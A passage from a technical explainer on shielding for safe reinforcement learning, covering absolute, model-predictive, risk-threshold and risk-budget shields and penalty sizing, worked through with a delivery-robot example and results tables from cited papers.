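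The shielded agent had no collisions and converged much faster than the unshielded agent. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, but it had many collisions before it learned to avoid the other drone.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, using an extended version of MiniGrid, a popular set of small grid worlds. The agent gets +1 for reaching a goal, −1 if an adversary catches it and −0.01 per step. The adversary patrols a fixed route, but the shield's model treats it as an opponent, and the shield's risk threshold is 0. Over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary. Its reward stayed low, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily throughout training.

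The first experiment had no collisions, which follows from the proof given that the simulator matches the model. In the MiniGrid tool they match because the software generates the shield's model from the simulated environment. The faster learning is more informative. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the shield takes over the hard part of the task, which is avoiding the second drone. The comparison somewhat favours the shielded agent, because it benefits from a complete model of the game while the unshielded agent has to learn everything from its rewards. Both papers report the results as curves and use the same shield-building program, Tempest. Pranger and Könighofer wrote one of the papers and co-wrote the other.

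Shields don't always speed up learning. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a restrictive shield can hinder exploration, and that an agent may generalise better if it has experienced some unsafe states.

### When no safe action exists

An absolute shield is impossible if the starting state is dangerous, and a single unlikely outcome can make every state in a model dangerous. Suppose the delivery robot's model also includes a fall on the detour, perhaps once in a million trips. The first round still adds only the ramp to the dangerous set. The second round adds the hall, because "detour" may lead to a fall and "ledge" to the ramp. The third adds the ledge's end, because its only action leads to the hall. No safe state is left, so the shield has no actions to allow.

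The calculation is correct for this model, since no policy can rule out a fall, but it does not account for how rare the fall is. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes a practical remedy of lowering the safety requirement, for example by accepting a small probability of harm. The designer could also delete the unlikely outcome from the list, which makes the shield computable again, but the guarantee would then no longer cover the fall.

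### When the agent leaves the safe states anyway

A shielded agent can leave the safe states only if something happens that the model excludes, or if the agent mistakes one state for another. The induction that guarantees safety then no longer applies, so the designer needs a fallback, which can be a predefined action such as braking or landing. The MiniGrid tool instead offers the actions with the lowest risk of eventually reaching an unsafe state.

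Ranking actions by risk requires probabilities. If someone sets the delivery robot down on the wet ramp, "back" has a risk of 0.2 and "forward" a risk of 0.5, provided that the robot keeps to the detour afterwards. The fallback therefore picks "back". With probability 0.8, the robot returns to the hall, where the absolute guarantee applies again.

The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues has no such fallback. When the environment does something the model excludes, their game moves to a "paradise state" that counts as won whatever the agent does next. This makes sense for the proof, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. In operation, however, the shield allows every action from then on. A designer using this construction should add an alarm or a fallback for that case.

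### When the model is too large

Linear time sounds cheap, but the size is that of the graph, and thirty on/off variables already give about a billion states.

A designer can often shrink the graph by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. The drone's shield, for example, doesn't need the temperature or the target's position. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that with such reductions, current methods handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. The ready-made tools are more limited. Pranger and Könighofer say their tool stores every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces.

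Another approach is to divide the model. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) does this for agents that observe only part of their state, which makes exact shields much harder to compute. The method splits the model into connected submodels, passes information between them and computes their shields in parallel. In tests with deep reinforcement learning, this saved time without weakening the shield.

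These methods don't apply directly when positions and speeds vary continuously, because the graph is then infinite. Some methods lay a grid over the continuous space. Model predictive shielding skips the advance calculation and uses simulation to test each action just before the agent takes it.

### Planning a recovery at run time

The induction proof works for any set that contains no unsafe state and in which every state has an action whose outcomes all stay in the set. The backward calculation finds the largest such set, W. Model predictive shielding uses a smaller one, and a program can test one state at a time whether it belongs to that set.

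The designer supplies a *backup policy*, such as braking as hard as possible. A state is *recoverable* if the backup policy, starting there, reaches a safe resting condition within N steps without breaking a rule on the way. At each step the shield then does the following:

1. It computes the state that the learned policy's action would lead to.
2. It simulates the backup policy from that state for N steps.
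3. If the state is recoverable, it lets the action through. If not, it executes the backup policy's action in the current state.

If the agent starts in a recoverable state, it stays in recoverable states. An action that passes the test leads to one by definition, and the backup action leads to one because it is the next move of a recovery already known to work. However, the shield also blocks some safe actions. Suppose the backup policy only brakes, and a car can no longer stop in front of an obstacle but could still safely swerve around it. The car's state is safe but not recoverable, so the shield blocks every action that leads to it.

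The backup policy also ignores the task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot whose direct path to the goal runs through an obstacle. Each time the learned policy heads for the obstacle, the backup policy stops the robot, and the robot learns nothing about how to get around the obstacle.

Their dynamic version puts a planner between the learned policy and the backup policy. When an action fails the test, the planner searches for a sequence a₀, …, aₙ that maximises

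R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

subject to the condition that every state s₀ to sₙ is recoverable. The last term is the learned policy's own estimate of what the future is worth after the n planned steps. The robot executes the first action and repeats the procedure in the next state. If the planner finds nothing, the backup policy takes over, so a bad plan can cost reward but never safety.

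During training, the agent records a large penalty for the action that failed the test and the true reward for the action the planner chose, so it learns which actions to avoid and which to take in their place.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that, as the planner's search effort grows without limit, the expected loss from its recovery actions shrinks at least in proportion to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps in the plan. With γ = 0.99, a short plan of five steps reduces the bound by only about 5%, so a good recovery depends mostly on a good estimate Q.

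The tests used n = 5 and covered 13 tasks, five with a static environment and eight with moving obstacles. In the gate tasks, the goal lies behind one or two rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. One type of vehicle controls its acceleration directly, and the other drives two wheels. The table covers the eight tasks with moving obstacles and gives results measured after training, averaged over five training runs. "Static backup" means ordinary model predictive shielding, and "planner" means the dynamic form.

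| Vehicle and task | Interventions per episode: static backup | Interventions per episode: planner | Return: static backup | Return: planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceleration, moving obstacles | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Acceleration, one gate | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Acceleration, two gates | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Acceleration, two thick gates | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
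| Two wheels, moving obstacles | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Two wheels, one gate | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Two wheels, two gates | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Two wheels, two thick gates | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

The table's columns average about 90 interventions for the static backup and 21 for the planner, which fits the paper's claim of 76% fewer. The paper's text gives the averages as 124.1 and 24.7, which don't match its table. The planner's gain in return is large in some tasks and absent in others. With two thick gates and direct acceleration, the static backup kept pushing the vehicle away from the first opening, and most runs never got past it. In many tasks the static backup intervened more often as training went on, because the learned policy explored less and headed more directly for the goal. In the static environments neither shield had to intervene after training,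 and in one of them, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the static backup earned slightly more (85.1 against 81.2).

Three comparison methods had no shield and only penalised or limited violations during training. They never achieved a positive return in the tasks with moving obstacles. Their violations ranged from none to about 12 per episode, depending on the method and the task.

Planning took 0.4 seconds per step whenever the shield intervened. A car at 10 metres per second travels 4 metres in that time. The code was unoptimised Python running on a single processor core, so a faster version is surely possible. However, the computation needed for a thorough search grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Longer plans may not be necessary. In the task with two thick gates and direct acceleration, nine-step plans led to faster learning than five-step plans, but the final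 performance was the same. One-step plans did much worse.

A more serious limitation for an agent whose actions can go wrong is that the method requires a perfect model in which every action has exactly one outcome. If a wheel may slip during the recovery, simulating the backup policy once doesn't prove that the recovery is safe. Other researchers have extended the ordinary form of the method to random outcomes, and Banerjee and colleagues expect that their form can be extended too. Until then, the delivery robot's designer would have to model "ledge" as an action that always reaches the ledge's end, and the shield would allow the robot to take it.

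## Allowing a limited risk of harm

When every action carries some risk, a designer can set a risk threshold and count a policy as safe if its total risk doesn't exceed it. The shield then needs a new test for actions, since an allowed action may now lead to states that aren't safe. Researchers have proposed several tests, but the simplest don't keep the total risk within the threshold.

### Testing the lowest risk after an action

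The shield in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests how low the risk can still be once the agent has taken the action. Let m(s) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from s that any policy can achieve. It is 1 in an unsafe state. Elsewhere,

m(s) = minₐ m(s, a), where m(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) m(s′)

and the sum runs over the next states s′. A program can start with m = 0 in every state that isn't unsafe and apply the equation repeatedly, so that the values rise towards the answer. The shield allows action a in state s if m(s, a) ≤ ε, where ε is the threshold.

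For the delivery robot, m is 0 in the hall, because the detour never fails, and 0.2 on the wet ramp, because the robot can go back and take detours from then on. "Ledge" leads to the ramp one time in ten, so its lowest attainable risk is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield allows it.

In the article, the risk often includes only harm within the next h steps. The designer can set h to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. The program then applies the equation h times, and its running time is proportional to the number of states, actions and steps.

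Unlike an absolute shield, a shield with a risk threshold can end up blocking every action even if its model is right. On the ramp, "back" has a risk of 0.2 and "forward" has a risk of 0.5. Both exceed the threshold, so the shield already needs its fallback after a slip.

### How small risks add up

Suppose the robot takes "ledge" once in each of ten deliveries, and after a slip it goes back and takes the detour. Each delivery then carries a risk of 0.02, and the chance of at least one fall is

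1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

The shield allowed each of these actions under a threshold of 5%, but the robot still has an 18% chance of falling. The cumulative risk passes 5% on the third delivery and reaches about 87% over 100 deliveries.

The test misses this because it covers only future risk and assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible from the next step on. After nine deliveries the robot is in the hall again, so the test gives "ledge" the same value as at the start, 0.02.

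*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with an agent that can take a risky action B at any of four steps. The total risk stays within 0.1 only if the agent takes B at most once. A shield could allow B whenever careful behaviour afterwards would keep the risk low, allow it only once, or never allow it. The article adopts the first option and acknowledges that the agent may then take B at every step. It objects to methods that remember past risks because they tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and because they block actions based on earlier risks that did no harm.

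This objection is partly right, since a robot that has survived nine trips is in no more danger on the tenth than it was on the first. But a guarantee of "at most 5% over ten deliveries" covers all the runs that could follow from the start, including those that end early in a fall, and the robot can meet it only by limiting how often it uses the ledge.

### Comparing an action with the safest one

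Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues proposed a different test in 2020, the δ-shield, which compares an action's risk with the lowest risk attainable in the same state. In the form that Heck and colleagues give, the shield allows action a in state s if

δ · m(s, a) ≤ m(s)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. The action's risk may then be at most 1/δ times the minimum.

This works badly for the delivery robot. The minimum risk in the hall is 0, so any δ above 0 blocks "ledge", even though its risk is only 0.02. On the ramp the minimum is 0.2 and "forward" has a risk of 0.5, yet with δ = 0.4 the shield allows it, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

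An additive version limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio. If the designer permits an increase of up to 0.05, the shield blocks "forward" on the ramp, where the increase would be 0.3. But it allows "ledge" on every delivery, so the robot again has an 18% chance of falling in ten deliveries. Heck and colleagues state that neither version guarantees any particular threshold, and that δ is hard to tune.

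### A drone in the wind

These shields can still be useful in practice. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which a learning agent must fly a drone carrying a package across a grid without hitting buildings. Each cell has its own wind direction, and the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone that way. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Another agent had no shield.

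The unshielded agent learned the shortest and narrowest path, which has a relatively high risk of collision. With a threshold of 0, the agent flew all the way around the building. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls.

Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 also learned faster and earned more than either the unshielded agent or the one that could take no risk. According to the article, this is because these shields remove only the routes that are too risky, which shrinks the search but keeps the good paths.

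The thresholds limit the lowest attainable risk over the 20 steps after each action, and a flight involves many actions, so they don't bound how often the drone crashes.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

With a threshold of zero, a shield can make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues use an example with only a coin flip to prove that no shield can always do both at a threshold between 0 and 1.

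The coin sends the agent to one of two states, "heads" or "tails". In each state the agent can choose a harmless action or a fatal one. The threshold is 0.5. Four policies choose without further randomness:

| On heads | On tails | Total risk | Safe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| harmless | harmless | 0 | yes |
| fatal | harmless | 0.5 | yes |
| harmless | fatal | 0.5 | yes |
| fatal | fatal | 1 | no |

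Suppose the coin lands on heads and the policy proposes the fatal action. If the shield blocks the action, it changes the policy "fatal on heads, harmless on tails", which was safe. If the shield allows the action, it must block the fatal action on tails, or the policy that is fatal on both sides would get through. But then it changes the policy "harmless on heads, fatal on tails", which was also safe. Every shield therefore either lets an unsafe policy through or interferes with a safe one.

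For other thresholds, Heck and colleagues add a random step before the coin. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, that step could cause harm immediately with probability 0.025, lead to the coin with probability 0.05 and otherwise end the run safely. The total risk is then at most 0.05 exactly when the risk at the coin is at most 0.5, so the same argument applies.

Shields in this sense have difficulty limiting the total risk because it depends on what the policy would do in every branch, and they receive only the run so far and the policy's current choice. A shield that could read the whole policy in advance could add up the risk across branches, but receiving so little information is also why shields work with any policy.

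### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield can still guarantee one of the two properties if it makes a fixed assumption about the branches that didn't occur. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the policy would have taken the safest actions in those branches, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes that it would have taken the most dangerous ones.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk that the policy has taken along the actual run:

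extra risk = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · [ m(sₖ, aₖ) − m(sₖ) ]

Here hₖ is the run up to step k, and Pr(hₖ) is the probability of that run given the choices made in it. The sum includes the action the policy is proposing now. The shield allows the action if the total is at most ε − m(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Otherwise it restricts the policy to the safest actions, those with m(s, a) = m(s). If a policy chooses at random, the shield averages m(s, a) over the policy's action probabilities.

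For the delivery robot, m(s₀) = 0, so with a threshold of 0.05 the total may be at most 0.05. The table shows what happens each time the robot is in the hall and proposes "ledge".

| Run so far | Probability of that run | Added by "ledge" | Total | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | allow |
| one ledge delivery, no slip | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.038 | allow |
| two ledge deliveries, no slip | 0.81 | 0.0162 | 0.0542 | block |
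| slip on the first trip, then back in the hall | 0.08 | 0.0016 | 0.0216 | allow |

After two ledge deliveries without a slip, the shield blocks the third "ledge" and every later one, but after an early slip and a return to the hall, it allows "ledge" without limit. The slip and return had a probability of only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so each further "ledge" adds very little to the total risk. Even if the robot takes the ledge for ever and never slips again, the additions sum to 0.0016 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.016, and the total never exceeds 0.036.

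A robot that keeps taking the ledge eventually falls. In one run in ten, it slips on the first trip and then falls, either on the way back or later, so the total risk is at least 0.1, twice the threshold. The shield gives little weight to the risks in an unlikely run. This is only justified if the robot would have been careful in all the other runs. If it takes risks in those too, the risks add up across runs.

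Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield never changes a safe policy. The shield's safety guarantee is weak. For any finite run, some safe policy would have made the same choices, but the policy the agent follows may be unsafe.

The pessimistic shield needs the *highest* probability of reaching an unsafe state, M(s), and the corresponding M(s, a). It adds up how much safer than the worst case the policy has been, and allows an action if

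Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · [ M(sₖ) − M(sₖ, aₖ) ] ≥ M(s₀) − ε

This shield makes every policy safe. It has the weak permissiveness guarantee, which means it may block a safe policy, but only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices so far.

Heck and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a three-stage run. At each of the first two stages, the agent can accept or avoid a 10% chance of harm, and at the last stage a 10% chance is unavoidable. The highest possible total risk is 0.271. With a threshold of 0.2, the policy must reduce that figure by 0.071 before the shield allows a risky choice. Avoiding the risk at the first stage reduces it by 0.081, so the agent may then accept the risk at the second, for a total risk of 0.19.

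The shield never allows the delivery robot to choose "ledge". Under the worst policy from the hall, the robot keeps taking the ledge and falls with probability 1. A detour only brings it back to the hall, where the worst case is the same, so no number of detours improves safety by this measure.

### Shields that can't allow anything more

Some shields between these extremes make every policy safe but can't allow any more policies without losing that guarantee. Heck and colleagues call them *saturated*. In the coin example, a shield can allow the fatal action with probability up to p on heads and up to 1 − p on tails. The total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Any p between 0 and 1 gives a saturated shield, and each one leaves a different set of safe policies unchanged.

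Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield, but their general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no way to compute one. They therefore work toward a saturated shield step by step, using records of what the agent has tried to do.

The construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of entries, each consisting of a run h and the choice d that the policy proposed after it. For each entry, the program adds that choice to the ones the shield allows, together with the choices leading up to it, and computes the risk of the most dangerous policy that would now get through:

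V(h) = max { m(s), the largest value of Σₐ d(a) Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(h, d, a, s′) over the allowed choices d }

where s is the last state of h, and d(a) is the probability that choice d gives to action a. If V at the start is at most ε, the program keeps the entry, and otherwise it discards it. Every shield along the way is safe, and the sequence approaches a saturated one.

For the delivery robot, the program can accept "ledge" for the first delivery and again for the second if there was no slip, which brings V to 0.038. Accepting "ledge" a third time would bring V to 0.0542, above the limit of 0.05, so the program rejects that entry. With V at 0.038, a risk of 0.012 remains for all other runs together. The run with an early slip and a return has probability 0.08, so from there on the shield can accept an additional risk of at most 0.012 / 0.08 = 0.15. The optimistic shield set no limit at that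 point.

The order of the log matters because a useless risk near the top can take up allowance that could have been left for a useful one later. The designer can reduce this problem by filtering the early entries with another shield.

A designer with no log can build the shield while the agent is working. This online version starts with the safest actions, records what the policy proposes during each episode, and updates the shield before the next. It therefore blocks each risky choice the first time the policy proposes it.

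Updating at every step would avoid this delay, but it isn't safe. Suppose the policy in the coin example chooses a fatal action on both heads and tails. If the coin lands on heads, the program adds the fatal action for heads to the initial shield, finds that the new shield is safe and allows the action at once. If the coin lands on tails, it does the same with the fatal action for tails, again starting from the initial shield. The policy therefore does harm every time, even though each updated shield is safe.

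### What the constructed shields achieved

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on a small slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management problem with a battery that can run out, and two drone-delivery tasks. They used an agent that ignored safety, one trained to be timid and one that acted at random. The table shows results for the agent that ignored safety, at a threshold of 0.2. Each cell after the first two columns gives the probability of reaching an unsafe state and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

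| Task | Risk without a shield | Safest actions only | Additive δ-shield | Built online | Built from a log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0.125; 74% | 0.125; 94% | 0.125; 97% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.062; 87% | 0.097; 91% |
| Drone, small grid | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% |
| Drone, large grid | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% |

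The benefit to a designer is clearest in the corridor, where the agent was already within the threshold. The shield that allows only the safest actions still blocked 98% of the agent's choices, while the shield built from a log blocked 3%.

The additive δ-shield had no effect in two of the four tasks, and the agent exceeded the threshold. On the large grid it stayed within 0.2 and was more permissive than the constructed shields, but this was not guaranteed in advance. The multiplicative version allowed only the safest actions, because every task has a policy with zero risk. The pessimistic shield was also too conservative, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

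Constructed shields need a lot of data because a decision about one run doesn't apply to another. In most cases, the log-based shield nearly reached its final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps. For the random agent on the small drone grid, it allowed no more than the safest-actions shield (72%), presumably because a random agent rarely repeats a run.

Heck and colleagues also tested a version that decides from the current state alone. It allowed 81% in that case while keeping the risk at 0.027, but on the large grid with the agent from the table it allowed only 16%, against 74% for the version with history. Shields without history must treat every visit to a state the same way, so they can't allow a risk once and refuse it afterwards.

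Speed was less of a problem. The online shield handled at least about 700 decisions per second on one processor core, compared with more than 2,000 for the simplest shields. No constructed shield needed more than 500 MB of extra memory.

### Carrying a risk budget in the state

All the shields so far have to work without knowing what the policy would do in other branches. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the agent declare it. Each state carries a number q, the risk budget, which limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state from there on. The budget at the start is the risk threshold. At every step the agent chooses an action and also a budget q(s′) for each possible next state, under two conditions:

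Σ p(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q

q(s′) ≥ m(s′) for every possible next state s′

The average budget of the next states must not exceed the current budget, and each state's budget must be at least the lowest risk attainable from that state. If the agent chooses its action at random, the average is also taken over the actions.

These conditions bound the total risk. An unsafe state has m = 1, so a run that reaches one must have a budget of 1 at that moment. The average budget over all runs never rises above its starting value. The share of runs that reach an unsafe state therefore cannot exceed the threshold, no matter how the agent divides its budgets or how badly it is trained.

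The delivery robot starts in the hall with a risk budget of 0.05. To take "ledge", it has to reserve at least 0.2 for the ramp, which uses 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of the budget. The remaining 0.03 gives the ledge's end a budget of 0.03 / 0.9 ≈ 0.033, which the robot carries back to the hall. Taking "ledge" again reduces the budget to about 0.015. That isn't enough to take "ledge" a third time with certainty, but the robot may take it with probability about 0.74 and the detour otherwise, which uses up the original 0.05 exactly.

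If the robot slips after reserving only 0.2 for the ramp, it returns to the hall with a budget of zero and must take detours from then on. Reserving 0.28 instead would leave it with 0.1 after a slip, but with a smaller budget in the runs without one. The agent can learn which division of the budget yields more reward.

In the coin example, the agent has to divide its risk budget of 0.5 between heads and tails before the coin lands. A budget of 1 for heads and 0 for tails permits the fatal action on heads only. A budget of 1 for both would average 1, which exceeds 0.5, so the shield rules it out. Every safe policy corresponds to some permitted division, and the unsafe policy corresponds to none. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which covers shields that receive only the run so far and the proposed choice. This shield also needs the budgets, so a designer can't attach it to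 a finished policy that doesn't declare them.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that if m is exact, the best policy in the enlarged model is also the best safe policy in the original one. In practice the program approximates m, and the approximation must not be lower than m. The usual method starts from zero and approaches m from below, so stopping early would underestimate the risk and the proof would fail. The experiments therefore use a variant called interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound on m.

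The experiments combined this shield with PPO in grid worlds with bombs or lava, a data-buffer problem and a version of Pacman with over 100,000 safety-relevant states. Thresholds ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded agent stayed within the threshold throughout training and testing in every task. In the grid worlds, it reached or nearly reached the maximum reward of 1.

The shielded agent usually learned slightly slower than unshielded PPO, and much slower on two maps with lava, where the unshielded agent took a direct path to the goal that was too risky. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two standard methods that constrain learning through a cost signal, seemed to learn the safety constraint but earned much less reward. According to the paper, they may converge slowly when safety is very restrictive.

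The method assumes that the safety-relevant probabilities are known, so errors in them can break the guarantee. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shields built on single estimates of these probabilities can violate safety.

### Learning the budget's limits without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) keeps the risk budget but does not assume a known model. The environment assigns a cost to each violation, and the budget limits the expected total cost, with later costs counting for less. A neural network, the critic, learns to estimate the lowest expected cost attainable after each action, and this estimate is used in place of m(s, a).

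The policy proposes a probability and a budget for each action. If the proposal's expected cost exceeds the current budget, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest, with just enough weight to bring the expected cost within the budget. If even that action's estimated cost exceeds the budget, the shield takes it anyway.

Since the critic can be wrong, so can the shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that

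expected cost ≤ starting budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where Δ is the critic's largest error in any state and γ is the discount factor for costs. The bound holds during training too, but it can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound, while the cost limits in the experiments were 5 and 10. Discounting also weakens the guarantee for long missions. With the same γ, a violation after 500 steps counts for less than 1% of one at the start.

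Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the method can find the best safe policy, but only for environments in which every action has a single outcome. When an action has several outcomes, *PROSH* divides the budget by a fixed rule that gives each next state the critic's minimum for that state plus the same surplus. The agent therefore can't save its surplus for the next state where it would be most useful, though it can in the model-based version. They suggest learning how to divide the budget as future work.

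They tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. In two tasks, where a robot has to run fast without breaking a speed limit, the cost always stayed under its limit. In two others, where a vehicle circles inside a boundary, the cost stayed under its limit only after the first few steps. In the last two, where a vehicle drives to a goal among hazards, the average cost stayed under the limit, but the range of variation between runs extended above it.

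That is safer than four of the five comparison methods, which exceeded the limit in most tasks. The fifth, PPO-Saute, was at least as safe but earned almost no reward in the two goal tasks. These results support *PROSH* as a practical compromise, but its guarantee does not rule out violations during training, since the bound concerns an average and the critic is least accurate at the start.

### Shielding whole manoeuvres

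Another way to manage without a model is to compute the probability that the next action is safe from logical rules and sensor readings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) introduced this approach. Instead of blocking actions, the shield changes their probabilities. If the policy π gives action a the probability π(a | s), the shielded policy gives it

π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, b) π(b | s)

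where the sum runs over all actions b. Safer actions become more likely, and the formula is smooth enough for a neural network to train through it.

The shield has no effect on the delivery robot in the hall, because "ledge" never causes a fall in its first step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this short-sightedness by applying the same formula to *options*, which are longer manoeuvres, such as "drive to the next junction", each with its own policy and stopping condition.

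The probability that a whole option is safe is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps. A critic learns it from experience. After each step from s to s′ under option o, it moves its estimate for s towards

P(safe | s, a) · [ β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P̂(safe | s′, o) ]

where β(s′) is the probability that the option stops at s′, and P̂ is the critic's current estimate for the rest of the option. No transition probabilities appear in this formula, since the experienced steps take their place.

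Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated town where an agent has to reach a goal but pedestrians occupy the shortest route during school time. The larger map also has a military zone that the agent must always avoid. On the smaller map, the agent repeats its previous move with 30% probability regardless of the action it chooses, so it can fail to brake in time. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

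On the larger map, the agent had almost no violations when its critic was trained in advance. When the critic learned alongside the policy, the agent had 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent choosing among the same options. On the smaller map, option shielding had 98% fewer violations than action-level shielding with a pretrained critic, and 75% fewer with a critic that learned alongside the policy. All methods reached nearly the best possible reward on the smaller map.

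The online figures are the fairer comparison because a pretrained critic begins with experience that the other agents lack. The agent may also do harm if it has to collect that experience in the real environment.

The method also requires someone to supply the options, each of which must end within a bounded number of steps. It assumes that the safety of one step is independent of the others once the path is fixed. In the experiments, the safety rules were correct and the sensors had no noise.

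Even if all of this holds, the method sets no risk threshold. Suppose the robot is equally likely to choose the detour or an option that takes the ledge and goes back after a slip. The ledge option is safe with probability 0.98, so reweighting only lowers the chance of choosing it from 50% to about 49.5%. Over ten such choices, the robot still has about a 9% chance of falling. If a policy always chooses the ledge option, dividing by the sum restores its probability to 1, so the shield has no effect.

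## Setting penalties so that safe actions always rank higher

A designer can penalize the agent for reaching an unsafe state instead of restricting it with a shield. If the penalty is large enough, the dominance condition holds, and an optimal policy takes only safe actions even without supervision. The main difficulty is determining how large the penalty must be.

### The delivery robot's penalty

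The delivery robot has only one safe state with a choice in it, the hall, so the dominance condition comes down to one comparison, "detour" against "ledge". Count a single delivery without discounting, and let P be the penalty for a fall. "Detour" is worth 6. On the wet ramp, "back" returns the robot to the hall with probability 0.8, where it can still earn 6 by the detour, and otherwise ends in a fall:

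Q(ramp, back) = 0.8 × 6 − 0.2P = 4.8 − 0.2P

"Forward" is worth 5 − 0.5P, which is less than "back" for any penalty above about 0.67. The value of the ledge is therefore

Q(hall, ledge) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (4.8 − 0.2P) = 9.48 − 0.02P

and "detour" outranks it once P exceeds 174.

Now suppose the ramp is a smaller hazard and the robot slips onto it one time in a hundred instead of one in ten. The ledge is then worth 9.948 − 0.002P, and the penalty must exceed 1,974. With a slip probability of w, the condition is

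P > 20/w − 26

so a one-in-a-million slip calls for a penalty of about 20 million. An absolute per-action test gives the same answer in all these cases. The ramp is on the list of outcomes, so the test blocks "ledge".

Under this formula, making the floor less slippery can make the optimal policy riskier. Suppose the designer measures a slip probability of 0.1 and sets the penalty at 200, which is enough to keep the optimal policy off the ledge. Then someone improves the floor and the probability drops to 0.08. The penalty now has to exceed 224, so the optimal policy switches to the ledge, and the risk per delivery rises from zero to at least about 1.6%.

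If N more deliveries follow, all by the detour, a fall also forfeits 6N in later rewards, so the threshold drops to 174 − 6N. With 29 deliveries still to come, the robot needs no penalty. But on the last delivery, a fall forfeits no later rewards, so the threshold is 174 again and a smaller penalty is still not enough.

### A bound from the latest step at which harm must come

Calculating the 174 required the complete model, but Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient penalty from only the lowest and highest reward per step, r_min and r_max, the discount factor γ, and a number of steps H. After an unsafe action, the agent will reach an unsafe state within H steps, whatever it does next. For a car, H is roughly the number of steps it takes to brake to a standstill, because a collision that braking can't prevent will happen before then.

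In their construction an unsafe state is final, and the agent pays C at every step from then on. An unsafe action can at best earn r_max for H steps before the payments begin:

best unsafe value = [ r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ ] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a safe state, from which some policy never meets harm. Even if that policy earns the lowest reward at every step, the action is worth at least

worst safe value = r_min / (1 − γ)

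The dominance condition holds if the best unsafe value is below the worst safe value. Solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

The table applies this to rewards between 0 and 1. Since the agent receives the penalty C at every step forever once it reaches the unsafe state, the last column gives the equivalent one-time penalty for reaching that state, C / (1 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Steps to harm H | C must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
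| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 100 | about 37,600 | about 376,000 |

We can check the first row using C = 0.2. The best unsafe value is (0.0956 − 0.2 × 0.9044) / 0.01 ≈ −8.5, and no safe action is worth less than 0, so every safe action ranks higher. With C = 0.1, the best unsafe value is about +0.5, so the bound no longer guarantees the ranking.

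Thomas and colleagues define the horizon as starting when the agent is in an irrecoverable state, but in their proof they count from the unsafe action that took it there. A designer who uses the published version should therefore add one step to the horizon. With γ = 0.99, the correction is about 1% of the first term.

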